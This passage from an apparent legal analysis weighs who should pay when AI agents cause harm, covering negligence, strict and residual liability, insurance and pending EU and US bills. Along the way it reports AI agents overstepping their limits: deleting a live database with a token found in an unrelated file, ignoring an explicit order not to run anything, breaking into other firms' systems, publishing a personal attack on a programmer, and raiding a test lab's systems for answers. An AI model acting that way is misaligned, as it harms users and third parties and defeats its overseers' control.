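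Physical injury is different. Suppose a similar company keeps records for medical clinics, and its agent deletes them in the same way. One clinic has to use a three-month-old copy, which does not show that a patient has since reported an allergy to penicillin. A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient becomes seriously ill.

She has a good claim against the software company. It could expect that losing medical records would endanger patients, so it owed them reasonable care. It breached that duty by leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach and by keeping no recent backup elsewhere. Causation is fairly easy to prove, because a copy from the night before would have shown the allergy. The company might answer that the doctor should have asked her about allergies, and a court could then divide the responsibility between the company and the doctor.

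If her only complaint were that nobody watched the agent, she would probably lose, because a person watching could not have stopped the deletion in time. Her case depends on what the company did before the agent started.

She might also lose if the company had taken the sensible precautions. Suppose the agent changed one line in her record instead of deleting the database, and the nightly backup copied the error. The company had given the agent access only to the records it needed, and no affordable check would have caught the change. She is just as ill, but the company did not breach its duty. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Negligence is not adequate for this patient unless she has another claim, such as one against the agent's producer.

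According to Herbosch, American law has no single duty of care for AI users. What they owe depends on their relationship with the injured person. A doctor who relies on an agent, for example, owes a patient the care of a competent doctor. Herbosch would expect more of users who know more. A user who understands the field and has been thoroughly warned by the producer should face something close to strict liability for relying on a simple tool. For complex systems such as self-driving cars, he thinks the standard should be lower because hardly anyone can make a fully informed choice. He would also relax it slightly for people who supervise repetitive, routine work, because humans are bad at such supervision.

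Although the complexity of coding agents would reduce their users' duty of care on this view, PocketOS did not need to understand the model to check what its own token could do. A court could accept that the company couldn't understand the agent's reasoning and still expect it to know which credentials it had left unsecured.

### Must the user foresee the particular act?

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm. PocketOS did not foresee that an agent would look through an unrelated file, find a token for web addresses and use it to delete live data. Whether this matters depends on how specifically a court describes the event.

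| What the user had to foresee | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| The agent would use a web-address token to delete the live database | Probably not |
| The agent would go beyond its task and damage something it could reach | Yes |
| The agent would cause some kind of harm | Yes, but so would almost any tool |

The first description would excuse nearly every user, since agents seldom fail twice in exactly the same way, and the third would excuse almost nobody. Herbosch argues that negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, which supports the second description. When users decide to rely on an agent, they know that it may make mistakes and roughly what those mistakes could damage. He compares relying on an agent to any other decision to take a risk, where the legal test is whether the risk was reasonable.

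Older cases support him. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion that followed burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025) give the other side some support in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*. They argue that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to predict how an agent will carry out a request or how far it will follow instructions. For example, a research agent might use different sources from those the user specified. But a user who knows this also knows that instructions may not be enough. If anything, this unpredictability strengthens the case for limiting what the agent can access, because such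 limits work even if the user can't predict what it will try.

Herbosch's own reasoning raises a more serious difficulty. He relies partly on existing systems performing specific tasks and, like Selbst, accepts that the kind of harm may become harder to foresee as agents become more autonomous. In February 2026, for instance, a programmer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. A user who set an agent to improve software might well have expected bad code, but probably not an attack on someone's reputation.

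Public reports of failures add to what users ought to expect. Crane lists earlier incidents to show that Cursor's safeguards were unreliable. In one, from December 2025, an agent deleted files and shut down programs after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". These incidents are useful evidence against Cursor, but they also weaken any argument that PocketOS could not have foreseen a deletion.

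Jurors may apply a stricter standard than the law does. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that they may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies to document their risk controls. After an accident the missing precaution looks obvious, so a dated record of what the company considered beforehand may be its best defence. Herbosch likewise expects that users who keep no logs of an agent's performance will struggle to prove they were careful.

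### An act that nobody intended

Negligence does not require intent to harm, but most serious crimes require intent or something close to it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which deals mainly with UK criminal law, Joshua Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user never intended a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired people may not know what they are part of. The agent cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person.

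Krook works through five scenarios like this and finds that a party is not liable in 9 of 20 outcomes. That figure overstates the gap, because in five of the nine the party is the agent itself. In the pyramid scheme, though, every human involved might escape conviction. He proposes strict criminal liability for users when the danger is common knowledge, and separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

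Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a similar point about the United States. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. Prosecutors could charge an employee who broke into a competitor's computers, but they might have nobody to charge if an agent did it while pursuing a lawful task.

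The opposing view is that an agent's act is the act of whoever uses it. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took this approach to a chatbot's statements, and Schneier would extend it to agents generally. Contract law already works much like this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a company's software can bind the company to a contract that no employee has seen.

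This rule would be far better than negligence for an injured person. An employer already has to pay for an employee's careless mistakes. If courts judged the agent's conduct the same way, the patient would not need to show that the company had left a token in the wrong file.

The rule doesn't fully resolve Weil's objection. A court can treat the agent's act as the user's act, but the user still didn't intend to commit a crime. Legislatures could remove the intent requirement, as Krook suggests, at the risk of convicting people who took every reasonable precaution. Compensation doesn't raise the same objection, because making a careful company pay for damage is much less severe than giving its owner a criminal record.

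US officials have focused more on producers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. But Stanciuc reports that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame. The Air Canada and Munich decisions do not settle this, because both concerned false statements and the judges did not have to decide how closely a user must supervise an agent that acts.

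### Experts lose track of agents too

Organisations that specialise in AI can also miss what their agents do, though a court might expect more of them than of a small company like PocketOS. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that several other public services had been breached. The data reported as compromised were the answers to a test of hacking skill, which are fairly harmless.

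OpenAI was both producer and user, so it had better information about the agent than any customer would have, yet it learned of the harm after the injured party did. Reading a log every day is a small burden compared with the harm of an undetected break-in. The case for monitoring is stronger here than at PocketOS, because a person has time to step in when an agent keeps working for days, but not when it deletes a database in seconds.

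The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported an incident that month. According to Porcaro, during a test of hacking ability, a model tried to break into the institute's own testing systems to find the answers to a test that was impossible to pass. Although the systems did not belong to an outsider, the model still went beyond its task.

Both incidents involved tests of hacking skill, so they are weak evidence of how often agents attack strangers while doing ordinary work. But OpenAI's delay is a reason to doubt that even a knowledgeable user can rely on watching an agent. Blocking an agent's internet access protects outsiders even when nobody is watching, although some tests require that access.

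### Grading liability by autonomy

If users cannot control highly autonomous agents, the law could move liability to the producer as autonomy rises. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose this in the five-level scale published by the think tank interface. They would place an agent on the scale by asking:

- how general its functions are
- whether the user or the system decides when it acts and how
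- which outside tools and environments it can reach

The developers who take on liability at the higher levels include the firms that build the model and those that supply the software around it. An injured person could often hold these firms jointly responsible without having to work out which of them made the mistake. Liability could return to the user when an agent hands a decision back, if the user has enough warning and can step in.

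The scale is least clear in the middle. In the proposal's summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at level 3, but in the main text, users of level 3 agents are still in charge. Many disputes would probably arise at this level, because an agent that plans its own work but occasionally asks for approval could fit either description.

A rule that reduced the user's liability at higher levels of autonomy could reward carelessness, because an agent's level can depend partly on the user's own mistakes. PocketOS's agent started with a narrow task in a staging environment, but PocketOS had left a token in a file, and within minutes the agent had control of live data. Cars differ because a regulator can approve a car's level of automation before anyone buys it, and the driver cannot raise that level through carelessness.

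Such a rule could also encourage users to choose the most autonomous setting. *Acting with AI* proposes instead that users who switch off a meaningful chance to review an agent's actions may bear a larger share of the fault. The two proposals are compatible if courts separate what the user could control from what the user could not. The user would then be responsible for the access the agent has, and the producer for how the agent behaves within that access.

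Soder and colleagues want explicit standards of care for each level of autonomy, covering how users configure an agent and how developers prevent misuse. They also expect clearer liability to encourage developers to build in approval steps for risky actions, records of decisions and emergency overrides.

Dividing liability between developers and users still leaves out a company like Railway, which neither built the agent nor deployed it. Railway's unlimited tokens and missing confirmation step did as much to cause the loss as anything the agent's developers did. A court applying ordinary negligence could also ask whether Railway took reasonable care, but it could not work out how much Railway should pay from a scale that covers only developers and users.

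## What could protect injured people when the user's duty shrinks?

If software floods a flat even though the firm using it took every reasonable precaution, the resident has no negligence claim against the firm. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to compensate people in this position. The user could pay regardless of fault, or be liable for the software's mistakes as an employer is for an employee's. The producer could pay instead. Legislators could set fixed duties and have courts presume negligence when someone breaches them. Compensation could also come from compulsory insurance or a common fund.

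The choice of who pays also affects how many floods there are, because whoever pays has a reason to prevent the next one. A user can only run fewer tasks or buy better software, while a producer can rewrite the software.

### Strict liability for the user

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group recommended strict liability for technologies that operate outside private settings and could typically cause significant harm. The person who benefits from the system and controls its risk would pay. If a front-end and a back-end operator both had some control, the one with more control would be liable.

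The European Parliament's 2020 draft applied this idea to "high-risk" AI. An operator could not escape liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The draft capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million, so a family whose loss a court valued at $10 million would have received less than a quarter of it. For other AI, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault unless it could show that it had chosen, monitored and maintained the system with care. The draft never became law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation and it took a different approach in 2022.

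In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, Bertolini (2025) revives the proposal. He would make a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system, so that an injured person would not have to work out which of several firms made the mistake. That operator could then recover money from the others in the supply chain. He thinks courts would have little need for disclosure orders and presumptions, since nobody would have to prove fault.

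The plumbing firm's later version of the software causes an average of $2.50 of harm per task, and a $6 human review would prevent $1 of that. Strict liability would change some of the firm's decisions, but the firm would still skip the review because it costs more than the harm it prevents.

| Decision about the later version | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| What does the firm pay for harm, per task? | Nothing | $2.50 |
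| What would it save by reviewing a task for $6? | Nothing | $1 |
| Does it review each task? | No | No |
| Does it run a task that is worth $1 to it? | Yes | No |
| How much more would it pay for software that fails half as often? | Nothing | Up to $1.25 a task |

So strict liability does not bring back the duty to monitor. The firm would rather pay for the occasional flood than spend $6 on monitoring to save $1. But it now has a reason to use the software less, and would stop running the 60,000 tasks worth only $1 each to it. It would also install the automatic check without waiting for a court to require it, because the check costs less than the harm it prevents.

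Strict liability can still reward firms for adopting useful technology, though they often object that it discourages them. The software should be compared with the people it replaces. If plumbers carelessly make the same mistake once in 10,000 tasks, their employer pays an average of $5 a task for it. A strictly liable firm would still save $2.50 a task by switching to the software, which equals the harm the switch prevents. Under negligence, the firm saves the full $5, but half of it comes from leaving injured strangers to bear their own losses.

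A better objection is that the user pays for mistakes in software somebody else wrote. Bertolini answers that the user can recover the money from the producer. The user would often have to prove a defect, but a firm that uses the system and has records, a contract and an insurer can do that more easily than the injured woman downstairs.

The proposals' scope is a bigger problem for her. Software that runs the taps in rented buildings may not count as high-risk. If it doesn't, the Parliament's rule for other AI would apply, and the careful firm would escape liability.

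### Treating the software's mistake like an employee's

Beckers and Teubner reject strict liability as a general rule. They argue that it would unfairly burden operators, because programmers, producers or a whole industry may have created the risk instead. They also oppose separate rules for each sector, because legislators would regulate whatever technology was in the news. They ask why carmakers should face strict liability while hospital patients go unprotected from algorithmic errors.

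They propose a rule for each of their three cases. When software works as a person's assistant, as K1 did, the user would answer for its wrongful decisions as an employer does for an employee's. When people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise as a whole would be liable. When many algorithms interact, as in the flash crash, the industry would pay through a fund.

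Under the first rule, the injured person has to show that the software acted wrongfully, and courts have no settled way to decide that. In 2019 the expert group suggested that courts compare the system with a human doing the same job. Once systems outperform people, courts would instead compare the system with similar technology that the user could be expected to have.

| Mistake | Compared with a careful person | Compared with similar technology |
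|---|---|---|
| Software sends water into an open pipe | Wrongful, since a careful plumber would have checked | Wrongful if similar software would have detected the open pipe |
| A program misses a tumour that no doctor could see | Not wrongful | Wrongful if similar programs would have found it |

The second comparison could help patients who have no claim under the first. But if courts compared every program with the best one on the market, users of every other program would be liable for any mistake the best one avoids. The expert group's wording is milder, because a small hospital might not be expected to have the best program.

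Courts would also have to choose between judging the single mistake and judging the system's overall record. Employers are liable for single mistakes. A plumber who has worked faultlessly for 20 years is still careless on the day he forgets to check a pipe. If courts treat software the same way, the woman wins even though the software makes half as many mistakes as plumbers do. If they judge the overall record, she loses, and so does nearly everyone else injured by a better-than-human system.

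Judging each mistake on its own gives the firm much the same incentives as strict liability. If a careful plumber would have avoided four in five of the software's failures, the firm pays an average of $2 a task, compared with $2.50 under strict liability. People injured by the other one in five receive no compensation.

The test of wrongfulness is more useful for financial losses. A successful trading program costs other traders money every day, so it would be absurd to hold its user strictly liable for every loss. A court could still make the user pay if the program spread false rumours to move a price. The test would help only where the law would hold a human liable for the same act, so it would not help a stranger whose financial loss was caused by someone else's mere carelessness.

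The main objection is that courts would have to assess the conduct of a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow. But courts could often judge the machine by what it did. A court doesn't need to read the code to see that the machine restored the water while a pipe was open. The objection is stronger for a diagnosis or a credit decision, where experts would disagree about what a competent system should have concluded.

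### Making the producer pay for what careful people cannot prevent

Gerhard Wagner argues in "Robot Liability" (2019) and later work that liability should fall on whoever has control, and that the producer controls how an autonomous system behaves. A passenger in a driverless car chooses whether to travel but, unlike the driver of an ordinary car, does not decide when to brake.

Existing product liability only partly follows this reasoning, because the injured person must show a defect. *Liability for Robots* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule without that requirement, called "manufacturer residual liability".

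| Was the operator careful? | Was the victim careful? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The operator |
| Yes | No | The victim |
| Yes | Yes | The manufacturer |

If the operator and the victim were both careless, one or both of them bear the loss, depending on the country's negligence rule. Both therefore keep their usual reasons to take care. The manufacturer pays for accidents that happen despite that care, even if its product has no defect.

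Guerra, Parisi and Pi leave malfunctions, such as bugs, to ordinary product liability. Their rule mainly covers what they call design limitations, which appear when a machine encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, a self-driving car may have no information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street at weekends. A court could hardly call the car defective for lacking that information. But a manufacturer that had to pay for the crashes would have a reason to build cars that collect information about such places and share it with one another.

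Suppose 100 firms each run 10,000 tasks a year with the plumbing software. Together they cause about 50 floods and $2.5 million of damage a year. If the producer could halve the failure rate by spending $1 million a year, it would prevent $1.25 million of damage. Under negligence, nobody has a reason to spend the money, because the users are careful and strangers bear the loss. Under the new rule, the producer would save a net $250,000 a year by spending it.

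When a court decides that users no longer have to monitor a system, residual liability shifts the loss from unmonitored mistakes from the user to the manufacturer. Under negligence alone, the injured stranger would bear that loss.

Bertolini gives the strongest evidence against relying on producer liability. He finds no sign that Europe's 1985 product liability law led firms to invest more in safety, whereas safety regulation and concern for reputation did. Few people sued under the 1985 law, and fewer won. Defenders of producer liability can reply that a law is unlikely to change what producers do if they rarely have to pay, and that claims would be easier if injured people did not have to prove a defect. That reply is reasonable, but nobody has tested residual liability in practice.

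The rule also gives the producer a reason to blame the user. The producer would search the plumbing firm's records for a missed update, and the woman might have to wait while the two argued. Legislators could avoid that delay by letting her collect from either and leaving the two to settle who owes what afterwards, much as British insurers will pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident.

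### Should the user or the producer pay?

Wagner thinks the producer should pay because it decides how the system behaves. Beckers and Teubner reply that the user decides to hand over the task, which creates a separate risk. Both are right about what each party controls. The practical question is whether a cost placed on one also reaches the other.

If the producer pays for the floods, it will raise its price. Guerra, Parisi and Pi call this a "percolation effect" and expect it to keep users from running too many tasks. This works if the producer charges per task, because the price rises by about $2.50 and the firm stops running tasks worth only $1. If the producer charges a flat yearly fee, an extra task still costs the firm nothing, so it runs all 100,000.

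A single price also doesn't reflect differences between users, such as the age of their pipes, which usually only the user knows. Suppose a failure causes $80,000 of damage in old buildings and $20,000 in new ones, and the software does half its work in each. The average harm per task is $4 in old buildings and $1 in new ones, but every user pays $2.50, so firms with old buildings use the software too much and those with new buildings use it too little.

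If users pay for injuries, their demand for safer software can give the producer a reason to improve it. Each of the 100 firms would gain $12,500 a year from software that failed half as often, so together they would pay up to $1.25 million more for it, enough to cover the improvement. But they would have to know that it failed half as often, and a single firm would need years to establish that.

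Producers can count tasks more easily than users can measure rare failures, which supports Wagner's view that producers should ultimately bear the cost of the software's mistakes. Beckers and Teubner have the stronger argument about decisions on where and how much to use it. An injured person also knows who manages her building, but may not know who wrote its software. A workable compromise would let her claim against the user, who could then recover from the producer unless the user's own choices had increased the risk. That recovery would be easy only if the user, like the injured person, did not have to prove a defect.

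### Fixed duties and a presumption of negligence

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, prefers to improve negligence. He thinks strict liability would burden people too heavily for machines whose whole purpose is to act in ways nobody can fully predict, and that courts would struggle to work out the right level of care case by case. He would therefore set some of the duties in advance:

- **Monitoring.** Automatic tools would look for unusual behaviour, as security software does on computer networks, and whoever ran them would have to warn people in danger.
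- **Emergency brakes.** Designers would include a way to shut the machine down or switch off its intelligence.
- **Support and patches.** Designers would use what the monitoring revealed to repair or recall machines already in use.

Anyone who missed a duty that applied to them would be presumed negligent. These duties suit autonomous systems better than requiring somebody to watch a screen, because software does most of the work of meeting them. The plumbing firm's automatic check is one example, and it costs far less than having a person review each task. Rachum-Twaig does not want people to press the emergency button at every alarm. A careless shutdown can itself be negligent, for example if it cuts off a building's water during a fire.

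Htin's requirements for human oversight, such as giving staff practice in handling a system's mistakes, are similar. A court can check whether a hospital met them without deciding whether a doctor should have seen an invisible tumour.

Product liability would no longer apply to people and firms that met Rachum-Twaig's duties, and an injured person would have to prove actual negligence. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a broader "carrot" approach of this type, in which companies receive immunity in return for steps such as outside audits and disclosure.

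That reward is the proposal's main weakness for injured people. If the plumbing firm and the producer both do everything on the list, the woman loses both her negligence claim and her product liability claim. Rachum-Twaig replies that the monitoring records may make real negligence easier to prove. The records would help the woman only against a careless firm.

The law professor David Vladeck argued in "Machines Without Principals" (2014) that people injured by autonomous machines should not go without compensation. Rachum-Twaig disagrees, because tort law has never compensated every injury. On an economic view, it should make someone pay only when that improves their behaviour, and on a rights-based view, only when they breached a duty to the victim. This is a fair account of negligence, but the economic view does not support leaving the woman uncompensated. If the firm had to pay, it would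 run fewer low-value tasks, and if the producer had to pay, it would improve the software.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

The Parliament's 2020 draft would have required operators of high-risk AI to carry liability insurance, and the expert group recommended compulsory insurance for some technologies. This insurance makes sure that a liable firm can pay, but it does nothing for an injured person if the firm is not liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Compulsory insurance therefore needs to come with strict liability or a policy that pays regardless of fault.

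An insurer covering the careful plumbing firm for all the harm its software causes would expect to pay out $25,000 a year. It might charge $32,000 to cover its costs and make a profit. If the insurer charged by the task and lowered the price for safer software, the firm would have nearly the same incentives as under strict liability. Insurers could also compare failure rates across hundreds of customers, which no single user can do.

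A fund would spread the cost more widely. The United States has one for vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. It compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A similar levy of $2.50 a task on the 100 plumbing firms would raise $2.5 million, enough to pay all 50 flood victims before administrative costs. Beckers and Teubner would use a fund where many algorithms cause harm together and nobody can trace the harm to one of them.

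Rachum-Twaig raises three objections to replacing lawsuits with insurance as a general rule. People may take less care when a policy or fund pays. Every country involved would have to join, since a robot might have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums for unpredictable machines and to decide which party should pay them.

The first objection is serious for a flat levy, because a firm whose software floods twice as many homes pays no more than the others. Charging firms according to their record would largely solve this, although a small firm may go years without a failure. International coverage matters less for a flooded flat, since a country can require insurance from anyone who runs software in its buildings. Rachum-Twaig himself accepts that compulsory insurance could work for self-driving cars and perhaps for medical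 robots.

Premiums are the hardest problem because the same software can fail for many users at once. Insurers can handle 50 unrelated floods a year, but if a bad update raised the failure rate back to one in 1,000 for a month, the 100 firms would cause about 83 floods that month instead of four. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A government could act as a backstop for such losses, though taxpayers would then carry part of the risk.

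If the firm and the producer both took reasonable care and nobody can prove a defect, the proposals lead to these results:

| Rule | Who pays for the flood? | What does the firm pay for harm, per task? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and ordinary product liability | Nobody | Nothing |
| Strict liability for the user, if it covers this software | The firm | $2.50 |
| Vicarious liability | The firm, if the software acted wrongfully | Up to $2.50 |
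| Manufacturer residual liability | The producer | About $2.50, if the producer charges by the task |
| Fixed duties, all met | Nobody | Nothing |
| Compulsory liability insurance alone | Nobody | Nothing |
| Fund paid for by a levy on tasks | The fund | About $2.50 plus costs |

### The directive Europe withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside its new product liability law. The directive would have kept liability based on fault but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that someone had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

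This would not have helped the woman against a careful firm, because there was no breach. It might have helped her against a firm that had left out the automatic check, but the firm could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the check would probably not have prevented the flood. The proposal therefore addressed the difficulty of proving carelessness more than the shrinking of duties.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Bertolini's study, which he finished in July 2025, compared four options:

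| Option | Bertolini's view |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the proposal | Reject, because national laws would drift apart |
| Keep it unchanged | Reject, as even worse than withdrawal |
| Add a clear fault rule for high-risk AI | An improvement |
| Replace it with strict liability for high-risk AI | Best |

He preferred withdrawing the proposal to passing it unchanged because he expected courts to avoid its complicated presumptions and rely on familiar national rules instead. The directive would then have left the law just as fragmented while making a better EU rule harder to pass. Now that the Commission has withdrawn it, a claim against a careless user depends on national law. Germany, for example, has its own rules for automated driving, but they don't help someone injured by a faulty program in a hospital.

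### The debate in Washington

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Trump has also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it did not specify what would happen to those that didn't. According to Stanciuc, the warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

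Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. But Eastland found that few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or how careful a developer must be. Under existing law, the woman would therefore have to pay for the lawsuit that settles these questions in order to recover her $50,000 loss.

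Ohm wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone. He also suggested letting people sue under the main federal hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack.

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and the Democrat Chris Murphy have planned a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Stanciuc instead describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits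 on a model's hacking skills.

Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A company that forgets about a powerful token in an old file, as PocketOS did, is careless but probably not reckless. A duty to set reasonable limits is closer to ordinary negligence. A careful user or developer would not have to pay under either standard.

News reports also disagree about whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while Roll Call and LaCasse described plans to introduce it.

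A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under the bill, called the CLAIM Act, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. This resembles the residual liability of Guerra, Parisi and Pi. Of the American proposals, it is the most likely to help an injured stranger when everyone was careful. It would help the woman downstairs only if the final law covers property damage and software like the plumbing firm's.

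Two other proposals would make users answer for some harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. An injured person could sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the injured person would not always have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A user could be liable for misusing or altering the system, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The producer would therefore be primarily liable, as Wagner would want, and the user secondarily.

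The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would override certain state AI rules but let states give people more protection. Courts would still have to decide how much supervision the duty of care requires of the user.

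| Proposal | Who could have to pay? | Could a careful party have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and users who misuse or alter a system | A developer could, for some defects |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and users | Probably not under its duty of care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and users, for hacking | No |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Yes |

Congress had passed none of these by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. They are preparing legislation on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but Trump could veto it.
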